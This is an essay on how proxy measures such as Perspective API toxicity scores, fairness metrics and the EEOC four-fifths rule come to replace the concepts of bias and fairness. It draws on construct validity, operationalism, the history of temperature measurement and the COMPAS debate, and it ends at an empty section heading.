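# How Measures Replace Concepts in Research on Algorithmic Bias

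## What it means for a measure to replace a concept

Researchers cannot directly observe bias, toxicity or unfairness in artificial intelligence (AI) systems. They instead measure a proxy, a quantity that they can observe and expect to vary with the concept, such as the ratio of error rates between two groups of people or the share of test questions that a system answers in a certain way. Over the years, this can lead to measurement substitution, in which researchers first call the proxy by the concept's name and then treat it as the concept itself, until "bias" refers to whatever a particular test scores.

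A measure has partly replaced the concept of "toxicity". The Perspective API, a free online service from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw, gives a piece of text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw trained it on comments from Wikipedia and news sites, and defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) used the score to grade text written by language models, and described the score's known faults. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that on the same prompts GPT-4 "produces toxic generations only 0.73% of the time", compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. The passage cites the dataset but does not name a classifier or define "toxic", so it presents a score designed for rude comments as a property of a language model.

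### Four levels of measurement

Social scientists have measured concepts like ideology and democracy for more than fifty years, and they have terms for the steps between a word and a number. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) apply these terms to AI, adapting a four-level scheme that the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier published in 2001. The background concept is everything that people mean by a word, including conflicting meanings. The systematized concept, or construct, is one explicit definition, narrow enough to specify what an observer should look for. The instrument is the measurement procedure, such as a classifier, a set of instructions for human annotators or a scoring rule. The measurements are the numbers it produces. The step from construct to instrument is called operationalisation. In everyday use, "measure" covers both the instrument and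 its numbers.

Bias in the text that a language model writes includes slurs, stereotypes, worse answers for some users than for others and more, and people disagree about which of these matter. Wallach and colleagues define a narrower construct, text that demeans social groups. They first choose the groups, which are women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. They then take a list of observable patterns from linguistics and social psychology, such as equating a group with an animal, an object or a disease. To complete the construct, they specify how the patterns combine. In this case, the amount of demeaning text in an output is the number of times the patterns occur in it.

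Annotators then have to count the patterns. They could be sociolinguists, who are good at spotting them, members of the groups, who may know things sociolinguists don't, or crowdworkers, who are cheap. The instrument consists of the chosen annotators, their guidelines and the rule for adding up their counts. Keeping these levels separate helps show what a disagreement is about. An auditor who finds that a bug has dropped one pattern from the total is disputing the instrument. A disabled reader who objects that the list leaves out calling disabled people "inspirational" is disputing the construct, so fixing bugs would not resolve the objection.

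Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, use an example from outside AI to show how easily the choices can be overlooked. Suppose a researcher wants to know a person's socioeconomic status, *s*, but has only a record of the person's income, *î*. The researcher may assume that status equals true income (*s* = *i*) and that the record contains no errors (*î* = *i*). Together, these assumptions give *s* = *î*, which treats recorded income as if it were social position. An artist with a large fortune and a small income would then be ranked near the bottom in socioeconomic status. Jacobs and Wallach want researchers to write down and test such assumptions before using the numbers, though they do not object to proxies as such.

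People in machine learning often go from a concept to an instrument without first writing down the construct they want to measure. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs are two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping (datasets paired with scoring rules, used to compare systems). According to Wallach and colleagues, both came with only a high-level definition of a stereotype, so the crowdworkers who helped build them had to decide for themselves whether, for instance, a true generalisation counts as one. Without a written construct, critics have no definition to check the score against.

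The gap matters most for words like fairness, which Jacobs and Wallach call essentially contested, meaning that it has several reasonable definitions, some of which conflict. One school holds that similar individuals should receive similar treatment, and another holds that groups should. Each school has its own fairness metrics, which are formulas that compare a system's results across people or groups. Jacobs and Wallach argue that these formulas measure different constructs, so the debate over which one works best is about values, even though it looks technical.

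### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the named construct. Jacobs and Wallach stress that it is a matter of degree and cannot be established once and for all. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, add that it depends on the claim as well as on the test. A system's high score on International Mathematical Olympiad problems is fair evidence that it can solve linear algebra questions from a textbook, but much weaker evidence that it has reached human-expert-level mathematical reasoning.

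A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with other measures of the same construct. Many American school districts have used value-added models, which infer a teacher's effectiveness from changes in pupils' test scores. Jacobs and Wallach recount the case of Sarah Wysocki, a teacher who received a low score from such a model despite excellent reviews from her principal, her colleagues and her pupils' parents. A single disagreement is weak evidence against the model, but many would be a reason to doubt it. Agreement can also mislead, because two classifiers that learned from the same faulty labels will tend to agree with each other. Jacobs and Wallach warn that comparison with a poorly validated measure gives false comfort.

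A measure has discriminant validity if it agrees less with measures of other things than with measures of the same thing. A count of demeaning text should overlap somewhat with a count of negative text in general, since insults are negative. If the two counts always rise and fall together, the first probably measures negativity instead of demeaning content. Wallach and colleagues give a real example from mathematics, where some scores for "reasoning" correlate with how often particular numbers occur in a system's training data.

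In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from six leading conferences. Of these, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions contested, so about two benchmarks in five had a definition that most people would accept. Only 53.4% of the benchmarks came with evidence of construct validity, meaning evidence that they measured what they were meant to, even though the review accepted as evidence an author's suggestion that the design captured users' intentions better. The figures describe the wider field, since they cover reasoning and coding as well as bias, and they are imprecise, since the reviewers agreed only moderately with one another (a kappa of 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement).

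### The stages of substitution

Jacobs and Wallach observe that measurements "end up standing in for the constructs" they were meant to capture. In measurement substitution, people come to treat a measure as the concept it once approximated. The difference from ordinary measurement becomes clear when the score and the concept disagree. For example, toxicity classifiers have tended to give high scores to sentences such as "I'm a gay man". People can recognize those scores as mistakes only if they have an idea of toxicity that is independent of the score.

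The process has four stages, each of which would leave its own traces.

| Stage | What happens | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Researchers introduce the measure as a stand-in and state its limits | The founding paper gives a definition, a reason for using a proxy and a list of known faults |
| Loss of caveats | Later papers cite the measure without its limits | A falling share of citing papers mention the definition or the faults |
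| Renaming | The measure takes the concept's name | Titles and conclusions use the bare word and draw inferences that the score cannot support |
| Displacement | The score decides whether new work is good, and the older meaning no longer serves as a check | Researchers side with the score against other evidence, or stop collecting any |

Gehman and colleagues clearly documented their decision to use the classifier's score as a measure of toxicity. They headed the relevant part of their paper "Operationalizing Toxicity" and explained that they had at least 80 gigabytes of text to score, far too much for human annotators. They described the classifier's bias against text that mentions minority identities and text in African American English. They also tested it by hand. On 100 documents from the web, three authors' judgments agreed with the classifier 88% of the time, with a correlation of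 0.83. On 100 passages written by the language model GPT-2, agreement fell to 80% and the correlation to 0.65. The score was therefore weaker on machine-written text, which many later papers used it to grade.

A lost caveat in a single paper is weak evidence, because authors run out of space and expect readers to follow a citation. Renaming is even harder to interpret, because people often shorten names. A researcher who writes "toxicity" but would readily explain the classifier if asked has only abbreviated. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) shows that the two stages can occur separately. One of its research questions is whether reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, "elicit more toxicity" than others. The question uses the bare word, but the paper's appendix names Perspective and gives the cut-off of 0.5. The stages need not occur in strict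 order, and one field may have reached displacement while researchers in a neighbouring field still list caveats.

*Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), a replication study of GPT-2, shows signs of displacement. Its stated aim is to establish the model's "ground-truth toxicity characteristics". It describes Perspective as industry-standard and, citing convention, counts every output that scores 0.5 or more as unsafe for deployment. In 2020, that threshold was used to sort prompts into two groups. One small study cannot show that a whole field thinks this way, but Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) make the larger claim in *Bye Bye Perspective API*. After surveying 241 papers, they argue that the field's working definition of toxicity "collapsed into a single system's decision threshold". Theirs is a position paper, and they acknowledge that their account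 of how Perspective became entrenched rests on qualitative evidence and a literature search.

### Neighbouring problems and rival names

A measure can be poor without replacing the concept it is meant to measure. Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience, received a value-added score of 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Readers can see that the model failed because they have their own idea of what a good teacher is and know that a teacher's quality does not change that much in a year. The measure would replace the concept if they lost that idea. This can also happen with a good measure, and may happen more easily, because people have few occasions to remember the difference between a score and the quality it measures when the score is usually right.

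Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people aim at it. Jacobs and Wallach report that when districts tied teachers' jobs to value-added scores, schools manipulated the scores and teachers taught to the test. This didn't require anyone to change their mind about good teaching, since a teacher can drill a class for an exam they think is bad. Substitution can happen even when nobody is aiming at the measure. For example, a political scientist might run ten years of old messages through a classifier and announce a rise in "toxicity", though the people who wrote the messages had never heard of the score.

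Substitution and the problem described by Goodhart's law reinforce each other, since a developer who mistakes the score for the concept has no reason not to train a system to improve that score. Hartmann and colleagues adapt the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's well-known version of the law when they write that once Perspective "became the measure, it ceased to function as one". They object to both problems. Developers trained models on Perspective's labels and then graded them with Perspective, which is an example of Goodhart's law, while researchers substituted the measure for the concept by using Perspective's threshold as their definition.

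Another possibility is distribution shift, a change in the data that a system sees. A classifier trained on one year's comments will miss slurs that people coin later. "Toxic" still means what it did, and retraining may bring the classifier up to date. Sometimes the thing being measured changes. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of height, which decreases as adults age, so a lower reading can be correct. In principle, a researcher can separate these possibilities. Rescoring old texts with a new version of the classifier isolates a change in the instrument, and scoring new texts with the old version isolates a change in the data. To detect substitution, the researcher has to keep the classifier and the texts fixed and look at what people conclude from the same score.

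Researchers have not settled on a name for the process. Flater (2024), in *Measuring social consensus*, uses "surrogate measures" for the stand-ins and "streetlight effect" for the habit of measuring what is easy to count. Flater also quotes an earlier author's very similar idea that once a scale exists, "the concept of the quality is altered to coincide with the scale of measurement". *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) discusses the "fallacy of reification", the treatment of an abstraction as a concrete thing, which can occur without any measure. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), a thesis on evaluating generative AI, separates what a benchmark claims to measure from what its dataset tests, and warns that the two can be conflated. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, write of the "naturalisation" of ground truths, by which a benchmark becomes a de facto standard and its scores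 are treated as facts about the world. The term "measurement substitution" covers the whole process, of which each of these terms describes only a part.

When a measure replaces a concept, the words stay the same but what they refer to changes. "This model is less toxic" could express a judgment about abuse in one paper and describe a classifier's output in another published ten years later. A reader who assumes that both uses mean the same thing commits what psychologists call the jingle fallacy, the assumption that things with the same name are the same. Truman Lee Kelley discussed it in a 1927 book on educational measurement. Whether such a change is always a mistake is disputed, since physics benefited from replacing "hot" and "cold" with thermodynamic temperature.

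Several kinds of evidence bear on how far measures have replaced concepts in AI research. Theoretical arguments concern what would count as a mistake. Case histories can trace a single measure from its first caveats onwards, though writers tend to choose cases that went badly. Literature surveys show how often definitions are missing. Validity tests show how far a bias score departs from other signs of bias, but they do not show that anyone has forgotten the gap. Controlled experiments test for that forgetting by studying surrogation, the psychological tendency to treat a measure as the thing measured. Observers of research communities have examined why people keep using measures they know are flawed.

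## Theoretical arguments about when substitution is a mistake

There is a serious argument that measurement substitution is not always a mistake. If a concept means nothing beyond the way people measure it, a measure cannot replace it. If the concept means more, a measure may still improve it, as the thermometer improved the concept of temperature. It is less clear that either defence works for fairness or bias.

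### Operationalism

The more radical defence comes from the American physicist Percy Bridgman, who wrote in 1927 that a concept "is synonymous with the corresponding set of operations". On this view, called operationalism, length is whatever people do with a ruler to get a number. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang traces the idea to two experiences. The first was in Bridgman's laboratory, which reached pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had produced before. Every known gauge broke at those pressures, so it was unclear what a claim about the pressure meant. The second was Einstein's special theory of relativity. Physicists had taken for granted that two distant events could happen at the same time, until Einstein pointed out that this had no fixed meaning without a procedure for checking it.

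Operationalism does not justify the renaming stage of substitution, in which people define a word by a score but keep drawing conclusions from the word's older meaning. An operationalist could say that "toxicity" is what the Perspective API scores, and that this is a definition and so cannot be a mistake, but that defends only people who infer nothing from the older meaning. Astronomers measure the distance to the moon with light, because no ruler reaches it, and Bridgman concluded that they are using a different concept of length, which strictly needs its own name. He let scientists keep the old name if the two methods agreed wherever both worked, but only as a convenience. By the same rule, "toxicity" would need a new name whenever Jigsaw changed its classifier, and nobody could infer from a low score that readers would find a text less abusive.

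Philosophers raised several objections to the doctrine itself. Donald Gillies observed that if a method defines its concept, the method is automatically valid, and it makes no sense to ask whether it measures the right thing. Researchers would then have no reason to study construct validity and no grounds for calling a toxicity score mistaken. Carl Hempel objected that defining a new concept for every method would give science endless concepts of length and temperature, when it aims to connect phenomena using only a few concepts. Bridgman accused Einstein of abandoning the operational approach in general relativity. Einstein replied that a physical theory can be useful even if some of its assertions cannot be tested separately.

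Bridgman later admitted that the claim about synonymy went too far when taken out of context. Even the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, whose school had used operationalism against introspection, wrote that it "cannot be taken literally", in a passage reproduced on the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 28* page. A milder version survived in psychology. Edward Tolman, who studied rats, treated hunger as the time since an animal's last feeding, without denying that hunger is a feeling. The philosopher Uljana Feest reads such definitions as provisional tools that experimenters use to tell other researchers what they count as evidence of hunger. On this reading, a measure may stand in for a concept as long as researchers remain willing to revise it.

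### How temperature and the thermometer corrected each other

Chang's history of temperature shows what such revision can achieve. Early thermometers disagreed badly. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of course notes on Chang's book of the same name, compares three thermometers that all read 0°C in freezing water and 100°C in boiling water. When the mercury thermometer read 50, the alcohol one read 44 and the water one read 26. To find out which was right, a researcher would need to know how each liquid expands with temperature, but learning that would require a thermometer that was already right.

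In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to avoid this circularity by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions and calculating the temperature of the mixture. When the calculated temperature was 40 on a scale from 0 to 80, a mercury thermometer read 38.6, an alcohol thermometer 33.7 and a water thermometer 19.2, so De Luc chose mercury. His calculation assumed that every degree of warming takes the same amount of heat. John Dalton, who held a different theory of heat, thought the mixtures were hotter than De Luc had calculated, and René-Just Haüy, who held yet another, thought they were colder.

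Henri Victor Regnault made progress in the 1840s by requiring only that thermometers of the same type agree with one another, whatever the true temperature was. Mercury thermometers failed this test because different kinds of glass expanded differently. When an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer in ordinary glass read 354°C and one in crystal read 360.5°C. Air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within about 0.3°C of each other. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026) points out that this showed the air thermometer was more consistent than its rivals, not that it was correct. The test also assumed that a real physical property has no more than one value in a given situation, which Chang calls the principle of single value.

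The theory came later, when William Thomson, the future Lord Kelvin, defined temperature through thermodynamics, without reference to any particular substance. *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer*, a nineteenth-century paper, reports that James Joule and Thomson then found by experiment that Regnault's air thermometers agreed with the new scale in practice. By then the instruments had improved a great deal with very little theory behind them. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. Researchers start from knowledge they cannot fully justify, use it to build something better, and then use the result to correct the starting point.

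The older concept remained useful because people could use it to detect a bad instrument. Kilns were hot enough to boil mercury and melt glass, so the potter Josiah Wedgwood measured their heat by how much pieces of clay shrank. Converted to ordinary degrees, his scale gave 21,877°F for one furnace. The chemist John Frederic Daniell could see that the scale was wrong without a better thermometer. On Wedgwood's figures, he objected, silver melted at four and a half times the temperature of red heat, but anyone who had worked with silver crucibles knew that silver melts soon after it glows bright red. The NYU notes add that the standards Wedgwood's critics preferred were individually no better established than the clay, and that their main strength was their agreement with each other.

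Researchers measuring temperature had several instruments that worked on different principles, everyday knowledge that could show when an instrument was wrong and, eventually, a theory that explained why the good instruments agreed. Researchers measuring bias often lack instruments that work on different principles. Air, clay and silver respond to heat in different ways, so it would be a strange coincidence if instruments based on them agreed without measuring the same thing. Agreement between classifiers trained on the same labels is not evidence of this kind, because the shared labels could explain it.

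Historians also picked out temperature after it had succeeded, and we cannot infer from one success how often the process works. Some researchers have tried to apply the lesson to social concepts. Cupples, in *Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task*, argues that measures of quality of life face the same circular problem as early thermometers and develop in a similar way. Flater takes temperature as a model for measuring consensus and says a quantity may replace a qualitative idea if it serves the same purposes. Flater notes that even temperature does not always pass that test, because setting a room to a particular temperature does not guarantee that the people in it feel neither hot nor cold.

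### Essentially contested concepts

If fairness is essentially contested, as Jacobs and Wallach argue, two fairness metrics can disagree and both be right, because they measure different constructs. Regnault, by contrast, could assume that when two thermometers disagree, at least one of them is wrong. Jacobs and Wallach's main example is COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 journalists showed that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk score corresponded to the same probability of reoffending in both groups.

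The two findings are compatible. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed why with an equation that Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, reproduce:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here *p* is the share of a group that reoffends. PPV, the figure Northpointe relied on, is the share of people rated high risk who reoffend. FNR is the share of reoffenders not rated high risk, and FPR is the share of non-reoffenders rated high risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that PPV is 0.6 and FNR is 0.4 in both groups, but half of one group reoffends and only a quarter of the other. The false positive rate is then 40% in the first group and 13% in the second. Unless prediction is perfect, two groups can have equal PPV and equal error rates only if they reoffend at the same rate.

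More data would not show whether Northpointe or the journalists were right about fairness, because the choice between their standards is one of values. Northpointe's standard requires a score to mean the same thing for everyone who receives it, and the journalists' standard requires the groups to suffer comparable errors. Jacobs and Wallach complain that the mathematics hides this choice from the people it affects most. If so, a researcher who treats one formula as the definition of fairness has taken a side in a moral dispute, perhaps without noticing, which is a different kind of mistake from trusting an inaccurate measure.

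People disagree about what fairness means, but Dalton and Haüy also disagreed about what temperature was. The difference is that later experiments and theory could settle the dispute about temperature. Part of the COMPAS debate doesn't depend on values, though. COMPAS defines reoffending as a new arrest, which leaves out crimes that never lead to arrest and includes false arrests. People on both sides could agree that this is a fault.

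Jacobs and Wallach think researchers can keep measuring contested concepts as long as they state which meaning each measure is for, whereas some traditions in social science require a single agreed meaning first. The temperature model then applies again to the narrower construct, which researchers can test with several instruments and revise. They still can't measure the concept as a whole. Jacobs and Wallach cite four philosophical accounts of equal opportunity and estimate that formulas comparing groups could capture at most one or two of them.

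### Whether fairness is a property of algorithms

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who co-wrote the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, makes a stronger claim in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025). He argues that the statistical properties of algorithms have "at best a nebulous relationship with real-world outcomes for people". Outcomes depend on the whole institution that makes a decision, including its staff, rules and appeals process. If fairness is a property of that larger system, asking whether the algorithm alone is fair is a category error, because it ascribes the property to the wrong kind of thing.

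Kentucky's use of risk scores in bail decisions is his clearest evidence. White defendants benefited more than Black defendants after the state introduced the scores. The economist Megan Stevenson found that this happened because judges in mostly white rural counties became more lenient than judges in racially mixed urban counties, not because of the scores themselves. Within any one county, releases rose by similar amounts for both groups. A fairness metric computed from the scores alone would not have shown this difference between counties.

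Vendors of hiring software advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of no vendor that has let outsiders test whether its product predicts job performance. Journalists found that one video interview tool gave the same candidate a much higher score after they digitally added glasses or a bookshelf. Such a tool could treat men and women equally and still make all of them perform for a machine whose scores don't predict who would be good at the job. Employers use these tools mostly for low-paid work, so the burden falls on poorer applicants. Narayanan notes that fairness definitions leave out this effect because they usually apply to one system at a time.

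These cases show that fairness metrics leave out a great deal, but they don't establish a category error. How closely a statistic follows outcomes is an empirical question, and the answer probably varies. Narayanan accepts that attention to biased algorithms sometimes led to a remedy, as when Amazon scrapped a résumé screener that disadvantaged women. The choice of metric can also affect people's lives. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025), in *Measuring the right thing*, describe simulations of bank lending in which equalising approval rates across groups often left the poorer group worse off, because more of its members received loans they couldn't repay. Equalising false positive rates (here, the rates of bad loans) avoided the disparity in defaults. But the researchers could discover this only by modelling the borrowers' finances as well as the algorithm, which is close to what Narayanan recommends.

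The textbook argued more mildly that fairness metrics are at best diagnostics that can warn of a discriminatory system, and should never be constraints to satisfy. On this view, substitution is still a mistake, but the metrics have some use. Narayanan also limits the essay to systems that make decisions about people, and excludes generative AI. A chatbot's insult reaches its reader directly, without a judge or case worker in between, so a score for generated text may be more closely related to harm than a risk score is. Extending the category-error argument to bias benchmarks for language models would require a separate argument.

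### Keeping every metric or justifying one

Dai and Xiao see less of a problem in the conflict between metrics. They call a set of yes-or-no metrics for one concept inconsistent if no possible model satisfies all of them, leaving aside trivial cases such as perfect prediction. They would keep every metric in such a set, while many people respond to the conflict by looking for the one correct metric.

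They argue, first, that each metric expresses how some group of people understands fairness, so deleting a metric silences that group. They cite psychological research in which people from individualist cultures tended to favour equity, while people from collectivist cultures put more weight on equality and need. But computer scientists favour definitions that they can compute within a single system, so people whose idea of fairness involves remedying historical injustice may have no metric that expresses it.

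Their argument about information bears more directly on substitution. Ludwig Wittgenstein observed that no single feature is common to all games, though any two games may share some. Dai and Xiao think fairness is similar, so each metric captures one cluster of its meanings and a larger set captures more. This argument has some merit, because when two scores both called fairness conflict, it is hard to mistake either for fairness itself. A fixed set could still replace the concept if people came to use "fair" to mean passing every metric on the list. Dai and Xiao recommend tolerance ranges, which require a system to satisfy each metric only approximately, and cite a study of 18 real datasets that found many models could do so. These ranges would need continuing scrutiny, because a cut-off can stay in use after the reasons for it no longer apply, as Perspective's 0.5 did.

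The remaining, practical argument is that training a model on conflicting objectives makes it harder for the model to exploit the quirks of any one of them. In one medical imaging study, adding a privacy objective reduced performance on the original hospital's data by 2% but raised it by 5% on data from elsewhere. This evidence concerns privacy and accuracy rather than rival definitions of fairness, and it is more relevant to Goodhart's law than to the meaning of words. Dai and Xiao partly concede an objection to their whole position, that the benefit comes from the metrics' diversity, not their inconsistency. They reply that diverse metrics almost always conflict in practice.

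A bank that reports every metric still has to decide whom to lend to, so Buijsman and Veluwenkamp want the people who assess a system to justify each metric in two steps. First, they ask what purpose the concept serves in that situation and choose the conception (a specific interpretation of the concept) that best serves it. They then derive a metric from that conception. For lending, Buijsman and Veluwenkamp use John Rawls's principle that inequalities should benefit the worst-off. They choose equal false positive rates because bad loans do the most damage to poor borrowers. In medical diagnosis, a missed illness may do the most harm, in which case the same principle would favour a different metric.

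Whether insurance premiums are fair depends on the conception of fairness. If everyone in a group should share all risks equally, as in many health schemes, premiums that vary with a person's health are unfair. If only people who face similar risks should share costs, as in car insurance, higher premiums for riskier drivers can be fair. Without a stated conception, an auditor could not tell from a table of premiums whether they are fair.

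The method has weaknesses, some of which Buijsman and Veluwenkamp acknowledge. They take their Rawlsian example from earlier work by Buijsman, which defended the choice of Rawls only by pointing to his influence. That gives a critic who prefers another theory no reason to accept the metric. The second step is also weak. Rawls cared about how well the worst-off live, but a bank could equalise false positive rates by making more bad loans to the richer group, which would help nobody. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp suggest that if an algorithm can satisfy the metric without satisfying the principle, assessors should measure the poorer group's financial position directly. This is close to Narayanan's position, since such a measure describes people's lives rather than the algorithm.

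The method would still give later users a written conception to check the score against, which helps only if they read it. The method would not satisfy those who argue that ethics cannot be benchmarked at all.

### How a fixed benchmark can change its meaning

A metric that was well justified when it was new can also lose its justification later, without anyone changing a single test question. Suppose a benchmark score *M* is the sum of two things:

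M = C + A

*C* is the concept, say a system's tendency to avoid stereotypes, and *A* is an unrelated ability that also raises the score, such as skill with multiple-choice questions. If *C* and *A* are independent, the correlation between the concept and the score across a set of systems is

corr(C, M) = √(var C / (var C + var A))

where "var" is the variance, a measure of how much the systems differ from one another. The formula follows because the covariance of *C* with *M* is just the variance of *C*, and the variance of *M* is the sum of the two variances. The numbers below are illustrative and do not come from any real benchmark.

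| Systems compared | var C | var A | corr(C, M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early systems | 1 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| Only the differences in C shrink | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| Only the differences in A grow | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Later systems, with both changes | 0.1 | 1 | 0.30 |

Among the early systems, the concept accounts for 80% of the variance in scores. Among the later ones it accounts for about 9%, so ranking systems by score mostly ranks them by skill at multiple-choice questions. Differences in *C* might shrink because every developer has dealt with the most obvious stereotypes. The benchmark has the same name and items throughout, so a strict operationalist would have to say that it measures the same concept. Regnault's mercury thermometers had a similar fault. The type of glass made little difference near 100°C, but by 350°C it shifted the reading by several degrees.

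The model assumes that the two parts add up, that the score contains no random error and that *C* and *A* are independent. Independence matters most. If *C* and *A* had a correlation of 0.5 in both periods, the correlation between concept and score would fall only from 0.94 in the first period to 0.69 in the second, because measuring *A* would also partly measure *C*.

Some evidence supports the assumption that *A* has become more important. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies suggesting that developers increasingly tune the training data of newer models to resemble benchmark tasks. This would raise the average level of *A*, but the formula depends on how much systems differ in *A*. If every developer tuned equally hard, all the scores would rise and the correlation would not change. It would fall if some developers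 tuned much harder than others. To find out whether this has happened to a particular bias benchmark, researchers would have to measure the correlation again for each new generation of systems.

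## Case histories from hiring law, criminal justice, income data and health care

Researchers need new data to find out whether a benchmark's meaning has drifted, but they can use existing documents to trace what people wrote about a measure. A regulation, the paper that turned it into a formula and the manual for software that computes the formula all have dates, so a reader can compare their wording and see which caveats disappeared and in what order. Such case histories cannot show how common measurement substitution is. Four well-documented cases concern hiring law, criminal justice, income data and health care.

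### The four-fifths rule

Under the American doctrine of disparate impact, an employer can be liable for a neutral-looking practice that disadvantages one group, even if nobody meant to discriminate. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, traces the doctrine to a 1971 Supreme Court case, Griggs v. Duke Power. The company had required workers to have a high school education or pass a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to doing the job well, and both disadvantaged Black applicants, so the Court ruled against the company.

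In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal bodies adopted guidelines on how employers should select staff, which include the four-fifths rule. Under this rule, if the share of applicants selected from a race, sex or ethnic group is less than 80% of the share selected from the most successful group, federal agencies will generally regard the gap as evidence of "adverse impact". Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, reprint the regulation and treat "adverse impact" as a synonym for disparate impact.

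Suppose an employer selects 45% of the women who apply and 60% of the men. The ratio is 0.45/0.60 = 0.75, which is below four fifths whether 40 people applied or 2,000. But the number of applicants makes a great difference to whether the gap could be due to chance. A standard test divides the gap by the random variation one would expect:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p̄(1 − p̄)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two selection rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of applicants, and *p̄* is the selection rate for both groups combined. Statisticians usually call a gap significant if *z* is above 1.96, because chance alone produces a gap that large, in either direction, only about one time in 20.

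| Applicants in each group | Selection rates | Ratio | Four-fifths rule | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 45% and 60% | 0.75 | Fails | 0.95 |
| 20 | 50% and 60% | 0.83 | Passes | 0.64 |
| 1,000 | 45% and 60% | 0.75 | Fails | 6.7 |
| 1,000 | 50% and 60% | 0.83 | Passes | 4.5 |

If the employer chooses 9 of 20 women and 12 of 20 men, it fails the test, but choosing one more woman would make it pass. With 1,000 applicants in each group, selection rates of 50% for women and 60% for men pass, even though chance would almost never produce such a gap. Under the regulation, a difference that passes can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and one that fails may not count if the numbers are small or a recruiting drive has brought in an unusual pool of applicants.

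Courts rely on the four-fifths ratio less than the agencies do, and they give more weight to statistical tests than to the ratio. A ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact. Watkins and colleagues explain that the plaintiff has to choose a population to compare with the workforce. In a case about women firefighters in Brooklyn, that could be the population of Brooklyn or of all New York City, and some plaintiffs have lost because they chose too broad a population. The parties may also disagree about which statistical test to use. In a 2016 case in San Francisco, one expert found a significant disparity with a chi-squared test and another found none with Fisher's exact test.

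The plaintiff must also show that a particular practice caused the disparity. In 1989 the Supreme Court held that workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery had not proved this merely by showing that most cannery workers were nonwhite and most other employees were white. If the plaintiff succeeds, the employer can respond that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact. An employer may therefore have acted legally with a ratio of 0.75 or illegally with a ratio of 0.85.

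In 2015 Feldman and colleagues turned the rule into a formula in *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact*. By their definition, a dataset has disparate impact if the minority's rate of favourable outcomes is at most 0.8 times the majority's. Watkins and colleagues trace how the wording changed from the regulation to this definition.

| In the regulation | In the formula | What the change leaves out |
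|---|---|---|
| Agencies generally regard a low ratio as evidence | A low ratio defines disparate impact | The rest of the legal test |
| Selection for a job | Any favourable outcome | The employment setting |
| Each race, sex or ethnic group | Any characteristic with two values | Differences among the groups that the analyst has merged |
| Comparison with the group that has the highest rate | Comparison with the majority | Cases in which the majority does worse |

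Using the majority as the comparison group can reverse a result. If an employer selects 45% of the majority and 60% of the minority, the ratio under the regulation is 0.45/0.60 = 0.75, which fails. Under the formula it is 0.60/0.45 = 1.33, which passes. The result also depends on which outcome the analyst calls favourable. Suppose a bank approves 90% of applicants from one group and 98% from another. The approval ratio is 0.92, but the bank rejects 10% of the first group and 2% of the second, a fivefold difference.

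By February 2022, the 80% threshold was a suggested setting in six of the seven fairness toolkits (programs that compute fairness metrics for developers) that Watkins and colleagues examined. The documentation for one of them, Audit-AI, described it as "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC", though the regulation contains no such requirement. Aequitas's developers applied a range of 0.8 to 1.25 to other metrics too, including comparisons of false positive rates, and wrote that any disparity within the range "will be deemed fair". Under that wording, the threshold alone determines what counts as fair, so the measure has replaced the concept. Many toolkits also include a technique from Feldman and colleagues' paper that alters the data to improve the ratio. An employer could use it without asking whether the hiring test was relevant to the job.

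The toolkits' influence is harder to judge. Watkins and colleagues cite at least 600,000 downloads, but more than half were of Microsoft's Fairlearn, the one toolkit that suggested no threshold. Downloads also do not show that anyone relied on the 80% setting. The term "disparate impact" spread less widely than the 80% figure, since only two of the seven toolkits used it for the ratio and others used terms such as "adverse impact ratio". Still, Fairlearn's lack of a threshold did not always keep its users from applying one. Watkins and colleagues found a data scientist who looked for a threshold in Fairlearn, did not find one, and took the 80% from IBM's toolkit.

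### Changes in hiring law since 2023

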